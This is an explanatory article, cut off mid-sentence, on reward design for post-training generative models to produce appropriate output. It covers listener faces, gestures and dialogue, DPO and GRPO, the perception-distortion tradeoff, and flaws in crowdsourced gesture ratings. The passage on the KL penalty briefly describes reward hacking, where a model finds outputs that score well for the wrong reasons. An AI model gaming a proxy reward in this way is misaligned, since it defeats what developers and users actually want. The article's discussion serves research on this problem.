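# Reward design for human-judged appropriateness in generative model post-training

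## Post-training, rewards and the meaning of appropriateness

Generative models produce faces, gestures, spoken lines and chat replies, and people judge much of this output by whether it suits the moment. To train a model to produce more appropriate output, developers need a number that training can increase, called a reward. They usually introduce it after the model has learned to imitate recorded human behaviour. Designing the reward is hard because appropriateness is a human judgement and a single situation often has many appropriate responses.

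Listener generation, the task of producing the face and head movements of someone listening to a speaker, is a one-to-many task, meaning that one input has many acceptable outputs. *GDPO-Listener* (Jin, Siniukov et al., 2026) gives the example of a speaker who asks, "Did your paper get accepted?" One listener nods with delight, while another looks sad and slowly shakes her head. Both reactions are natural, but a dataset of filmed conversations contains only the one that was recorded. Measured against that recording, which papers call the ground truth, the other reaction looks like an error. A model that trains to minimise its distance from such recordings drifts towards a stiff face somewhere between the two reactions.

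### From imitation to reward

In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, without training for a particular task. A typical example is LaMDA, a family of Google dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, which learned to predict the next piece of text in 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). A model with only this training can continue a conversation plausibly, but nothing in the training favours the continuation a considerate person would choose.

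Post-training is any training after that main run. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) train Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to predict a listener's facial movements from the speaker's words and video frames. They divide each facial parameter into 256 levels so that the model can output movements in the same way as words. A weakness of imitation, which they point out, is that it treats every recording as equally correct, so the model learns as much from a bored listener as from an attentive one.

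The reward stage comes next. The model produces outputs, people or a formula score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chen and colleagues have their fine-tuned model generate four reactions to each speaker clip, add the real recording as a fifth candidate, and ask annotators to rate all five. The best and the worst then form a training pair. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that this approach is used because judging is far easier than producing. Hardly anyone could write down the angle of the head and the height of the brows for every frame of a sympathetic nod, but most people can say which of two nods looks right.

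Not every system goes through all of these stages. Jin and colleagues train their motion generator directly on recorded conversations, without general pre-training, and then apply a reward. LaMDA's developers collected human labels but used them to train classifiers that filter and re-rank candidate replies. But the reward stage has spread quickly. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, survey one family of methods and find it used in image, video, speech and 3D generation.

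Many of these papers call the reward stage "alignment", but they use the word for quite different things, so one has to look at what a reward computes to know what the model has learned to do. For Chen and colleagues, alignment means training on what annotators preferred. Jin and colleagues also treat listener generation as an alignment problem, but they design their rewards to increase the variety and strength of movement. *Avatar Forcing* (2026), a system for interactive head avatars, uses the term for a stage meant to make reactions more expressive.

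### The objective and two ways to pursue it

Write $x$ for the context, meaning whatever the model receives (the speaker's words, voice and face, or the conversation so far), and $y$ for an output. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives each output a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A frozen reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, gives it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The reward is $r(x,y)$. The standard objective is

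$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of training contexts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. In short, the objective asks for high reward without straying far from the reference model. Developers include the KL penalty because the reward is nearly always a proxy, a computable stand-in for what people would say, and a model under no constraint tends to find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call that reward hacking.

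For any single context the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the best distribution, $y'$ runs over all possible outputs, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The best model multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Substituting $\pi^{*}$ into the bracket above shows that it is optimal, because the bracket becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\theta$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

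As an invented example, suppose the reference model keeps a blank face 90 per cent of the time, nods happily 5 per cent of the time and shakes its head sadly 5 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for the nod or the head shake and 0 for the blank face. With $\beta=0.5$, the blank face falls to about 55 per cent and each reaction rises to about 22 per cent. With $\beta=0.25$, the blank face falls to 14 per cent and each reaction rises to 43 per cent. The two reactions remain equally likely, whereas an averaging loss would have merged them. A reward that accepts several answers can therefore, at least in principle, preserve the variety of answers in a one-to-many task. But the formula cannot raise the probability of an output that has zero probability under the reference model, however high its reward.

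Real models have far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute $Z(x)$, so developers approach the solution indirectly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works from pairs of outputs. It begins with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

$$\Pr\big[\,y_w\ \text{preferred to}\ y_l\,\big|\,x\,\big]=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

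The left side is the probability that a person prefers output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ in context $x$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The larger the gap in reward, $\Delta$, the surer the preference. One can now solve the formula for $\pi^{*}$ backwards for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put this into the Bradley–Terry model. Both outputs answer the same context, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities that the models can report:

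$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over a dataset of contexts, each with a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. The other symbols mean the same as before. The loss falls when the model, compared with its reference, shifts probability from the rejected output to the preferred one. Training does not require a separate reward model.

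Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps an explicit reward and changes how training uses it. For one context the model produces a group of $G$ outputs, which receive the rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026), a paper on editing recorded speech, defines the advantage of output $i$ in the usual way:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_R$ their standard deviation (unrelated to the function $\sigma$ above). Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. If four reactions score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 give exactly the same advantages, which is a reason for unease about the division: a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025),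 on a speech synthesis model, drops $\sigma_R$ and uses only the distance from the mean, on the grounds that scaling introduces a bias tied to how difficult each input is.

Group comparison requires the reactions in a group to differ, since identical reactions get identical scores and leave nothing to reinforce. Jin and colleagues, who use a method related to GRPO, therefore add random noise to each generation step during the reward stage and leave it out when the finished model runs. Because the comparison is purely relative, the least bad reaction still receives a positive advantage when every reaction in the group is inappropriate to the situation.

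The choice between GRPO and DPO often depends on what data a developer has. *EchoAvatar* (2026), a system that animates avatars from live audio, uses GRPO with computed proxy rewards where no human labels exist and DPO where they do. According to the paper, DPO avoids the instability of a separate reward network. Neither method determines what the reward or the preferred output represents.

### Appropriateness, expressiveness and human-likeness

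Appropriateness, expressiveness and human-likeness are easy to confuse. Appropriateness is how well people judge an output to fit its context (what was said, by whom, in what situation). Expressiveness is how strong and varied the emotion or movement in an output is, whether or not it fits the context. Human-likeness, which many papers call naturalness, is how much an output looks or sounds like a real person's, regardless of context.

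Appropriateness, expressiveness and human-likeness can each be high while the other two are low. A crude line-drawn avatar that dips its head a few degrees when the speaker mentions a death is responding appropriately, but it is barely expressive and nobody would take it for a person. A face whose jaw jerks about and whose enormous grin flickers on and off while the speaker describes something disgusting is highly expressive, but neither appropriate nor lifelike. (Chen and colleagues use a milder example of a misfit, a happy listener opposite a disgusted speaker.) A photorealistic listener who blinks and shifts her gaze exactly as people do, but shows no reaction to "You passed the exam!", is human-like without being expressive or appropriate.

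Liao, Suh and colleagues (2026) observe in *GLARE* that the usual metrics for listener animation, which the field took from video generation, measure visual realism but not whether the listener reacted appropriately. Plausible movement can still come at the wrong moment or carry the wrong meaning. They argue that a reaction that comes too early often disturbs a conversation more than one that comes slightly late, because the listener seems to know what the speaker is about to say.

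Papers differ on whether naturalness includes appropriateness. Liao and colleagues write that the timing and type of reactions affect "perceived naturalness", which makes fit a part of naturalness. Chen and colleagues ask their annotators to rate naturalness and appropriateness separately. Song, Spitale and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple Appropriate Facial Reaction Generation in Dyadic Interaction Settings*, likewise treat appropriateness, diversity and realism as separate qualities. When a paper reports that people found its output more natural, they may have been judging how well the skin was rendered or how tactful the reply was, and readers can tell which only from the question the raters answered.

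### What makes behaviour appropriate

The definition above relies on human judgement without explaining where that judgement comes from. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) offer an account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They describe appropriateness as what guides people by prescribing and forbidding conduct, dress and speech, and say that people usually follow it without deliberating. They use an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight by a cancelled flight, phones an old college friend, Kim, who puts her up. In the morning Martha helps herself to food from Kim's refrigerator without a second thought. She also leaves the diaries on the bedroom shelf unread, although they would interest her more than the short stories she picks. Had she been stranded in Tokyo, where another college friend lives,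 she would have hesitated even to phone, because she would not know what an unexpected call means there.

Following the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, Leibo and colleagues model such choices as answers to three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? The answers come from precedent. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because others have done so before, and a sanction as any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown to a dismissal. A norm needs both, and choosing act $a$ over act $a'$ in context $c$ is normative when a convention shared across the whole society encourages $a$ or discourages $a'$ in that context. Norms determine what is appropriate among strangers, while among friends and family it depends largely on the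 history of the particular relationship, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish sanctions from rewards, though the two are similar. Reinforcement acts on whoever receives it, whereas a sanction can work on people who merely hear about it. If guests at a table gossip about someone who read another person's diary, everyone there learns from it, whether or not the culprit ever finds out. Convention also determines what counts as disapproval, so a newcomer may not notice a rebuke. In a reward-based model, by contrast, the modeller has to specify from outside what is good and bad. This matters for post-training because a developer who turns human approval into a reward measures the sanctions of particular people at a particular time, then holds that measurement fixed while the model trains.

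Standards differ between settings because nothing in an act itself makes it appropriate. Leibo and colleagues call this arbitrariness, meaning that a community could have settled on a different standard. People can still care deeply about arbitrary standards. Russian religious dissenters accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. Standards also depend on roles. A man may joke at his own father's expense, but a companion who agrees too heartily gives offence. Standards change over time as well. No individual can alter a norm, since its force comes from many people applying it in the same way, but once enough people shift, others follow. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a minority that held to a new convention won over the whole group once it passed roughly 25 per cent.

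They contrast this picture with a common version of AI alignment, which, on their reading, tends to look for an objective that everyone would share after enough reflection and then build it into the machine. They think that societies hold together without any such objective because norms and institutions keep disagreements from escalating. In practice, this means letting standards vary with the setting. For example, one language model might run behind two phone apps, one labelled as technical support and the other as a comedy-writing assistant. The model has the same abilities in both, but a joke that is welcome in the comedy app may be out of place in the support app, and the user accepts an app's norms by opening it.

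The contrast is sharpest with proposals for a single collective goal. It is weaker with work on "pluralistic alignment", which already tries to accommodate disagreement and which Leibo and colleagues discuss separately. One could also write "behave as the setting requires" into an objective and call the result alignment. Part of their argument is that the strongest models of the time came from imitating human language, not from reinforcement learning, and so had picked up common sense. This is less reassuring for a model whose last stage of training optimizes for a reward. They also grant that appropriate does not mean good. Societies that practiced slavery had standards of proper conduct for it, and everyday ideas about who should do thankless office tasks put more of them on women. A reward that captured appropriateness perfectly would also reward following norms like these.

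Before the theory was developed, Thoppilan and colleagues had observed in the LaMDA paper that social appropriateness depends on context and is not universal. Their labelling procedure took account of at least the conversational part of that context, because crowdworkers saw each reply together with the preceding dialogue when they marked whether it was sensible, specific and interesting. "Me too" in answer to "I love Eurovision" scores zero for specificity because it would suit many other remarks. Specificity was labelled because a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 per cent on sensibleness alone, so a reward for merely not being out of place would favour dull replies.

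### Why the reward needs the context

If appropriateness is a relation between an output $y$ and its setting $x$, a reward for it has to be a function $r(x,y)$ of both. A score $r(y)$ that depends only on the output cannot measure appropriateness, and tuning cannot fix this. Song and colleagues note that listeners may show much the same positive expression after a joke and after good news, so one output can fit many inputs. The same smile would be wrong after news of a death, but $r(y)$ would give it the same score there as after the joke.

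The solution to the KL-penalised objective shows what goes wrong when a reward ignores context. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reference model grins broadly at 30 per cent of jokes and 2 per cent of bereavements. The designer wants livelier faces and gives a broad grin one point more than any other reaction, whatever the speaker has said. The odds of a grin then grow by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, in every context. With $\beta=0.25$, the trained model grins at 96 per cent of jokes and 53 per cent of bereavements. Raising $\beta$ to 1 lowers these figures to 54 and 5 per cent, but no value of $\beta$ makes grins more common at jokes without also making them more common at bereavements. Any tact the trained model has comes from the reference model, and it disappears as $\beta$ approaches zero and the model grins at almost everything.

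It is harder to say how much context is enough. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026), a paper on acted speech, gives its model the scene, the character profiles and the preceding dialogue before it speaks the final line. Even this context is incomplete. Song and colleagues describe an employer who gives an employee the same compliment in the same manner on two occasions. The employee beams on one occasion and barely responds on the other because of a particularly bad day, and both reactions are appropriate.

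The question about the paper works the same way. The delighted nod and the sad head shake both look acceptable because the recording of the speaker doesn't include whether the paper got in. Jin and colleagues let a user supply some of the missing information through a text prompt that states the listener's intent. If the prompt says that the paper was rejected, the head shake fits and the nod does not, although the speaker's audio is unchanged. A rater who watches the clip without the prompt cannot tell which reaction is right, and a reward computed from the clip alone has the same limitation.

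## Why minimising error produces flat behaviour

Suppose a delighted nod counts as +1, a sad head shake as −1 and a motionless head as 0, and that listeners who hear "Did your paper get accepted?" nod and shake equally often. A model that can give only one answer must output a single number $a$. Error minimisation then penalises the squared distance between $a$ and whichever reaction the camera recorded.

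### Squared error favours the average

Write $Y$ for the recorded reaction in context $x$, and $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$ for the average of the reactions people give there. Adding and subtracting $m(x)$ inside the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2\mid x\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-m(x))^2\mid x\big]+2\,(m(x)-a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y-m(x)\mid x\big]+(m(x)-a)^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term is the variance of people's reactions, which does not depend on $a$. That leaves the last term, which is zero only when $a=m(x)$. So the best single answer under squared error is the average of people's reactions, even if nobody would ever react that way.

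In the example, the average reaction is 0, a motionless head. It lies at distance 1 from both reactions, so its squared error is always 1. A second real listener who hears the same question and reacts independently will agree with the first half the time, giving an error of 0. The other half of the time, one nods while the other shakes, and the error is $2^2=4$. The second listener's expected squared error is therefore 2, twice that of the motionless head. This holds in general, because the expected squared difference between two independent reactions to the same context is twice the variance, while the expected squared error of the average reaction is just the variance.

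Describing a real face takes many numbers per frame, and the derivation applies to each separately, so differences in timing alone are enough to flatten movement. If every listener dips the head by ten degrees, but half do it immediately and the other half do it one second later, the average is two dips of five degrees.

The same thing happens with real recordings. *Learning to Listen* (2022) trains a listener model on 72 hours of split-screen interviews and compares it with some deliberately crude alternatives. One of these, a frozen face with the median expression of the training data, has an average distance of 43.18 from the recorded expression. A randomly chosen clip of a real listener scores 54.58, and a clip taken from the moment in the training data when a speaker moved most similarly scores 45.76, so the frozen face beats both kinds of real movement. But the frozen face does worst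 on the Fréchet distance, which measures how far the distribution of generated outputs lies from that of real ones. It scores 64.48 thousand, compared with 43.53 thousand for the random clip and 20.66 thousand for the matched clip.

### The perception-distortion result

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. Their subject was image restoration, where an algorithm receives a blurred or noisy picture and has to guess the original. They call the average error against the original "distortion". By "perceptual quality" they mean how closely the distribution of restored pictures matches that of real ones. In the notation used here, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's output, they ask how realistic outputs can be when the error may not exceed $D$:

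$$P(D)=\min_{p(\hat{y}\mid x)}\ d\big(p_Y,\,p_{\hat{Y}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(Y,\hat{Y})\big]\le D$$

Here $\Delta$ is any measure of error, and $d$ measures the difference between the distributions of real outputs, $p_Y$, and generated outputs, $p_{\hat{Y}}$. By the theorem, $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and the curve is convex for most common choices of $d$. Once a model is on this curve, its outputs can become more realistic only if its average error goes up.

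When $d$ is the total variation distance, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, it measures how well a human evaluator could tell real items from generated ones. If an observer sees a single item, equally likely to be real or generated, the best possible success rate at identifying which it is is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

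| The model's behaviour | Expected squared error | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Always still | 1 | 100% |
| Nods or shakes at half strength, equally often | 1.25 | 100% |
| Still half the time, otherwise a full nod or shake | 1.5 | 75% |
| Full nod or full shake, equally often | 2 | 50% |
| Always a full nod | 2 | 75% |

The model that always nods has as much error as the model that reproduces both reactions, yet it is easier to detect. Along the curve, greater realism requires more error, but a model can also have the extra error without being any more realistic.

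Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the exact curve for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. This distance depends on how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The smallest error achievable at distance $P$ from the real distribution is

$$D(P)=D^{*}+(P^{*}-P)^2\qquad\text{for } 0\le P\le P^{*}$$

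where $D^{*}$ is the error of the averaging model and $P^{*}$ its distance from the real distribution. Both equal 1 in the example, so the curve is $1+(1-P)^2$. The half-strength listener sits on it, at $P=0.5$ and an error of 1.25. By this measure it is halfway to real behaviour, although an observer who knew that real reactions are always full-strength would catch it every time.

These theorems define "realism" without reference to context, so, as Blau and Michaeli point out, an algorithm could achieve perfect perceptual quality by returning random real pictures unrelated to its input. Their result therefore concerns human-likeness and does not automatically extend to appropriateness. For squared error, they show that outputs can match the overall distribution of real ones with no more than twice the minimum error. Freirich and colleagues add that the error is often less than double the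 minimum. In some Gaussian cases a deterministic model can match the overall distribution, roughly by scaling up its averaged output until it varies as much as real outputs do. But such a model still has only one reaction to each situation. To match what people do in each context, a model has to draw independently from the reactions people give there, and by the earlier calculation this produces exactly twice the minimum error.

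Changing the error measure does not remove the problem. Choosing the single most likely output instead of minimising squared error avoids blends, but it can still favour blank results. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy images of handwritten digits, with about one blank image for every ten digits. As the noise increased, blanks came to dominate the results. All blanks are identical, while any particular drawing of a 7 is rare, so a blank becomes the most likely image. Listening has much the same structure, since smiles vary more than still faces do.

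The limit also seems to matter in practice. Of 16 algorithms for enlarging images, none combined very low error with very realistic output on any of the six error measures used. Measures that capture the meaning of an image gave a milder tradeoff. But a model that is still some way from the limit can improve on both error and realism. The full model in *Learning to Listen* has a lower error than the frozen face (33.16) and a far lower Fréchet distance (3.55 thousand).

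### Diffusion and token models

Jin and colleagues extend the averaging argument to nearly all earlier listener models. They argue that these models, whether they use regression, diffusion or token prediction, minimise error against a single recorded trajectory and so produce the average of all possible futures, which they call "regression to the mean". This conclusion follows from the derivation above for regression, but not for diffusion or token prediction.

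A token model divides movement into a fixed vocabulary of short pieces and learns a probability for each possible next piece. Its loss is cross-entropy. If people produce piece $k$ with probability $p_k$ and the model predicts $q_k$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of people's behaviour, does not depend on the model. The loss is lowest when $q=p$. Faced with the question about the paper, an ideal token model gives the nod and the shake 50 per cent each, and sampling from it produces one or the other, never the still head in between. Each training example does contain only one recording, but over many examples the loss favours the correct odds.

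Diffusion models, and the closely related flow-matching models that Jin and colleagues use, are a subtler case because they do train on squared error. Training mixes a recorded reaction $y$ with random noise $z$ to give $u_t=t\,y+(1-t)\,z$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network takes $u_t$ as input and predicts the direction $y-z$. To generate a reaction, the model starts from pure noise at $t=0$ and takes small steps along the directions it predicts until $t=1$.

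Here the network averages the direction, given the current position. At $t=0$ the noise contains no information about the reaction, so the best prediction points at the average, and a single large step would land on the still head. After a smaller step, the position makes one reaction more likely. In the nod-or-shake example, the average reaction compatible with position $u$ at time $t$ is $\tanh\!\big(t\,u/(1-t)^2\big)$. Starting from noise of 0.8, one step ends at 0, two steps end at 0.66 and four steps end at 1.00, a full nod. Starting from −0.8 gives the same values with the opposite sign, towards a shake. With enough steps, a perfectly trained model reproduces both reactions in the right proportions.

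This may explain a result in Jin and colleagues' experiments. When they reduced the number of generation steps from 10 to 4, the error of the speaking avatar's lips fell from 2.95 to 2.61, but the mismatch between the listener's upper-face dynamics and real ones rose from 18.85 to 29.39. They give a similar explanation, that few-step sampling settles on a safe average.

*Avatar Forcing* also departs from the ideal by training on absolute rather than squared distance. This makes the best prediction a median direction, so the guarantee of recovering the whole range no longer strictly holds.

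Experiments support treating regression as a separate cause of flat behaviour. *Learning to Listen* includes a variant that predicts movement directly instead of choosing tokens. The variation in its expressions over time is 0.55, against 2.90 for real listeners. The paper's token-based versions reach 1.91 to 2.01 without any reward. According to *EchoAvatar*, early regression models of the gestures that accompany speech suffered from "mean-pose convergence", and the field moved to models that represent several possible motions.

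Jin and colleagues concede that large language models avoid the averaging effect because they train with cross-entropy on trillions of data points, but say that 3D face datasets are too small for this. But if more data can stop a token model from averaging, the loss did not cause the averaging. Their broader observation still holds, because models that could in principle reproduce the full range of behaviour are often flatter than people. The token models above still fall well short of 2.90. On recorded conversations with both talking and listening, the *Avatar Forcing* model had an expression variance of 1.408 before its preference stage, compared with 1.658 in the recordings.

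### Other causes of flat listening

The behaviour is flat partly because the training recordings are flat. *Avatar Forcing* compares speakers and listeners in ViCo, a dataset of filmed conversations, by measuring how much the overall strength of each person's facial expression varies. Listeners' expressions vary less, and the paper describes most listening data as inexpressive and often stiff. Some of the gap may come from the mouth movements of speech. People also often keep still while they listen, so a recording of a still listener is not necessarily a bad one.

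A model that perfectly learned a set of mostly neutral recordings would be still most of the time, but no flatter than the people in them, which is correct if the aim is to behave like those people. However, Jin and colleagues argue that training uniformly on such recordings makes a model overfit to stillness and suppresses rare reactions such as shock or enthusiastic nodding. Nucleus sampling, which many token models use, including the one in *Learning to Listen*, can make this worse. It discards the least likely options at each step, and in neutral-dominated data these are likely to include the strong reactions.

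Weak dependence on the speaker is another cause. When an avatar speaks, the sound of "ouch" more or less dictates an open mouth. When it listens, the other person's voice leaves many reactions open. The effect on a regression model is easy to state, because the variance of behaviour splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(m(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)\big]$$

A perfect regression model outputs $m(x)$, so it reproduces only the variation that the context explains. If the speaker's behaviour accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in listeners' smiles, the model's smiles will have 20 per cent of the real variance. This is why the same method can produce accurate lip movements, which speech largely determines, but a lifeless listener.

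In a token model, the weak link causes a different failure, which *EchoAvatar* describes as conditional collapse. The model predicts each piece of movement from the audio and the movement so far. Recent movement predicts the next piece so well that the model learns to ignore the audio. In a listener model, the same failure would keep a still face still whatever the speaker said. *EchoAvatar* addresses this by scrambling some of the movement history during training, so that the model has to use the audio.

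Sometimes behaviour is flat because the model never receives the information it needs to react. A version of *Avatar Forcing* that receives the user's voice but not their facial movement stays static when the user smiles without speaking. Yet its overall variance is higher than that of the version that receives both (1.586 against 1.408, both before the preference stage). The average amount of movement is evidently a poor measure of whether an avatar moves when it should.

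The effect of having little data is harder to establish. A small dataset contains few examples of any strong reaction and practically never shows two people reacting to the same moment, so the model has to infer the range of reactions from similar moments. This explanation is plausible, but Jin and colleagues do not isolate it, because their ablations remove text prompts, the reward stage and generation steps without changing the amount of training data.

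### Imitating inattentive listeners

Even if all of this were solved and a model reproduced the full range of recorded reactions in every context, it would also reproduce the reactions of bored listeners. If 30 per cent of the listeners in some situation looked distracted, a perfect imitator would look distracted 30 per cent of the time. *Learning to Listen* notes that even a slightly mistimed movement or a glance away can leave a speaker feeling misunderstood.

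The paper's human evaluation suggests how far imitation can go. Raters watched pairs of eight-second clips of grey 3D faces and chose the listener who seemed to be paying more attention. They preferred the generated listener to the real one 50.1 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. The conditions were favourable, since the test used one listener's identity and hand-picked moments such as jokes and sad stories. The result also shows that a model can match real people on apparent attention while moving less than they do. A tie with the recordings is about the most that imitation is meant to achieve, but a developer may want an avatar that listens better than the average person on a video call.

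### What a reward can repair

Of the model's faults, inattentive listening is the best suited to correction by a reward, because the model already produces attentive reactions, just not often enough. If attentive reactions earn a reward of 1 and distracted ones 0 in the KL-penalised objective, with $\beta=0.5$, the odds of attention grow by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, and distraction falls from 30 per cent to about 5. Developers could instead remove dull recordings before training, but deciding which to remove would take much the same judgement.

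A reward can also counteract data dominated by neutral behaviour by making rare reactions more common. If the model almost never produces a reaction, such as a gasp missing from a small dataset, better data is needed. Rewarding more expression brings the model closer to the people in the recordings only if it is flatter than they are. If those people were restrained themselves, the reward moves the model away from how they behaved, and someone has to decide whether that is an improvement.

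Fixing flatness caused by averaging in a regression model requires a different type of model. A reward for movement could push the still head to +1 or −1, but the model would then produce the same reaction every time it received the same input. GRPO could not train it, because its outputs for a given input would never differ. Flatness caused by too few generation steps is simpler to fix by taking more steps, though this requires more computation.

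Weak use of the speaker falls somewhere in between. Post-training can help if the model receives the relevant signal but underuses it. The model in *Avatar Forcing* took the user's face as input, and the preference stage cut the gap between the avatar's and a real person's synchrony with the user's expression from 0.042 to 0.003. The paper does not report this stage for the version without that input. A reward could at most have taught that version to smile more often during silences, whether or not the user was smiling.

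## Measuring human judgements of appropriateness

Distinguishing an avatar that smiles back at the user from one that merely smiles more often requires measuring how well each smile fits its moment. The obvious way is to show people the output and ask them. Researchers who generate gestures to accompany speech have done this on a large scale, and their first attempt shows how easily the answers can measure something other than appropriateness.

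The GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) challenges are shared evaluations of gesture models. Several teams train models on the same recordings, and the organisers animate the same avatar with every team's output. Crowdworkers then judge the clips, so differences in the results should come only from the models.

### The flaw in the 2020 ratings

The first gesture-generation challenge used about four hours of recordings of one male actor talking. *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 125 raters each. In one, raters watched silent clips and judged how human-like the motion looked. In the other, they also heard the speech and answered the question "How appropriate are the gestures for the speech?" on a scale from 0 to 100. They were told to disregard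 the quality of the motion.

Besides seven gesture systems, the organisers included the actor's real motion, both from when he said the words in the clip and from when he said something else. They intended the mismatched motion as a lower bound on appropriateness, since it had no connection with what the rater heard.

The matched motion received a median rating of 81, the mismatched motion 56, and the best system 50. A program that ignored the speech and replayed the actor's gestures at random would therefore have outscored every system in the challenge.

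The likely reason is that raters reward human-likeness even when asked to ignore it. As a simplified model, suppose that a rater's score for motion $y$ with speech $x$ is

$$s(x,y)=a\,H(y)+b\,L(x,y)$$

where $H$ is how human the motion looks, $L$ is how closely it follows the speech, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights the rater gives them. Mismatched human motion has no link to the speech, so $L$ is zero, but $H$ is very high. A synthetic system has a lower $H$ and, with luck, some $L$. Its total doesn't reveal how much comes from each. The actor's two scores are easier to interpret because both forms use the same motion clips, so $H$ is the same. Their mean ratings were 73.8 and 53.3. On this model the link to the speech was worth 20.5 points, and the other 53.3 had nothing to do with it.

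The raters distinguished appropriateness from human-likeness to some extent. One system that worked only from the transcript had a median of 55 for human-likeness and 38 for appropriateness, while another had 49 and 47. But the two judgements still influenced each other enough to make the ranking of systems hard to trust.

Energetic movement may have a similar effect. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Saund and Marsella in which raters watched real gestures without sound, read a transcript, and judged how well the gestures matched its meaning and how energetic the speaker looked. The raters showed no significant preference for the real gestures over randomly swapped ones, and they tended to rate the match higher when the speaker looked more energetic. The recordings showed someone talking freely, and Nagy and colleagues think such monologues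 contain few gestures closely tied to meaning. Even so, using ratings like these as a reward might train a model to gesture more energetically.

### Comparing a system with itself

The 2022 challenge changed the task instead of relying on better instructions. As Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, the organisers picked 48 short stretches of speech from recorded conversations and collected each system's motion for all of them. They then shuffled each system's motions so that none stayed with its own speech. This gave each system two videos for every stretch of speech, with the same audio and avatar. One showed the motion the system had produced for that speech, and the other showed motion it had produced for different speech. Both motions started at the beginning of a phrase, and the organisers adjusted the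 length of the mismatched one to fit.

Raters saw the two videos side by side, in random order, and chose the one whose motion better matched the speech in rhythm, intonation and meaning. They could also call them equal. The organisers split the ties evenly and reported how often raters preferred the matched motion. If $y'$ is the mismatched motion, the expected difference between the two scores is

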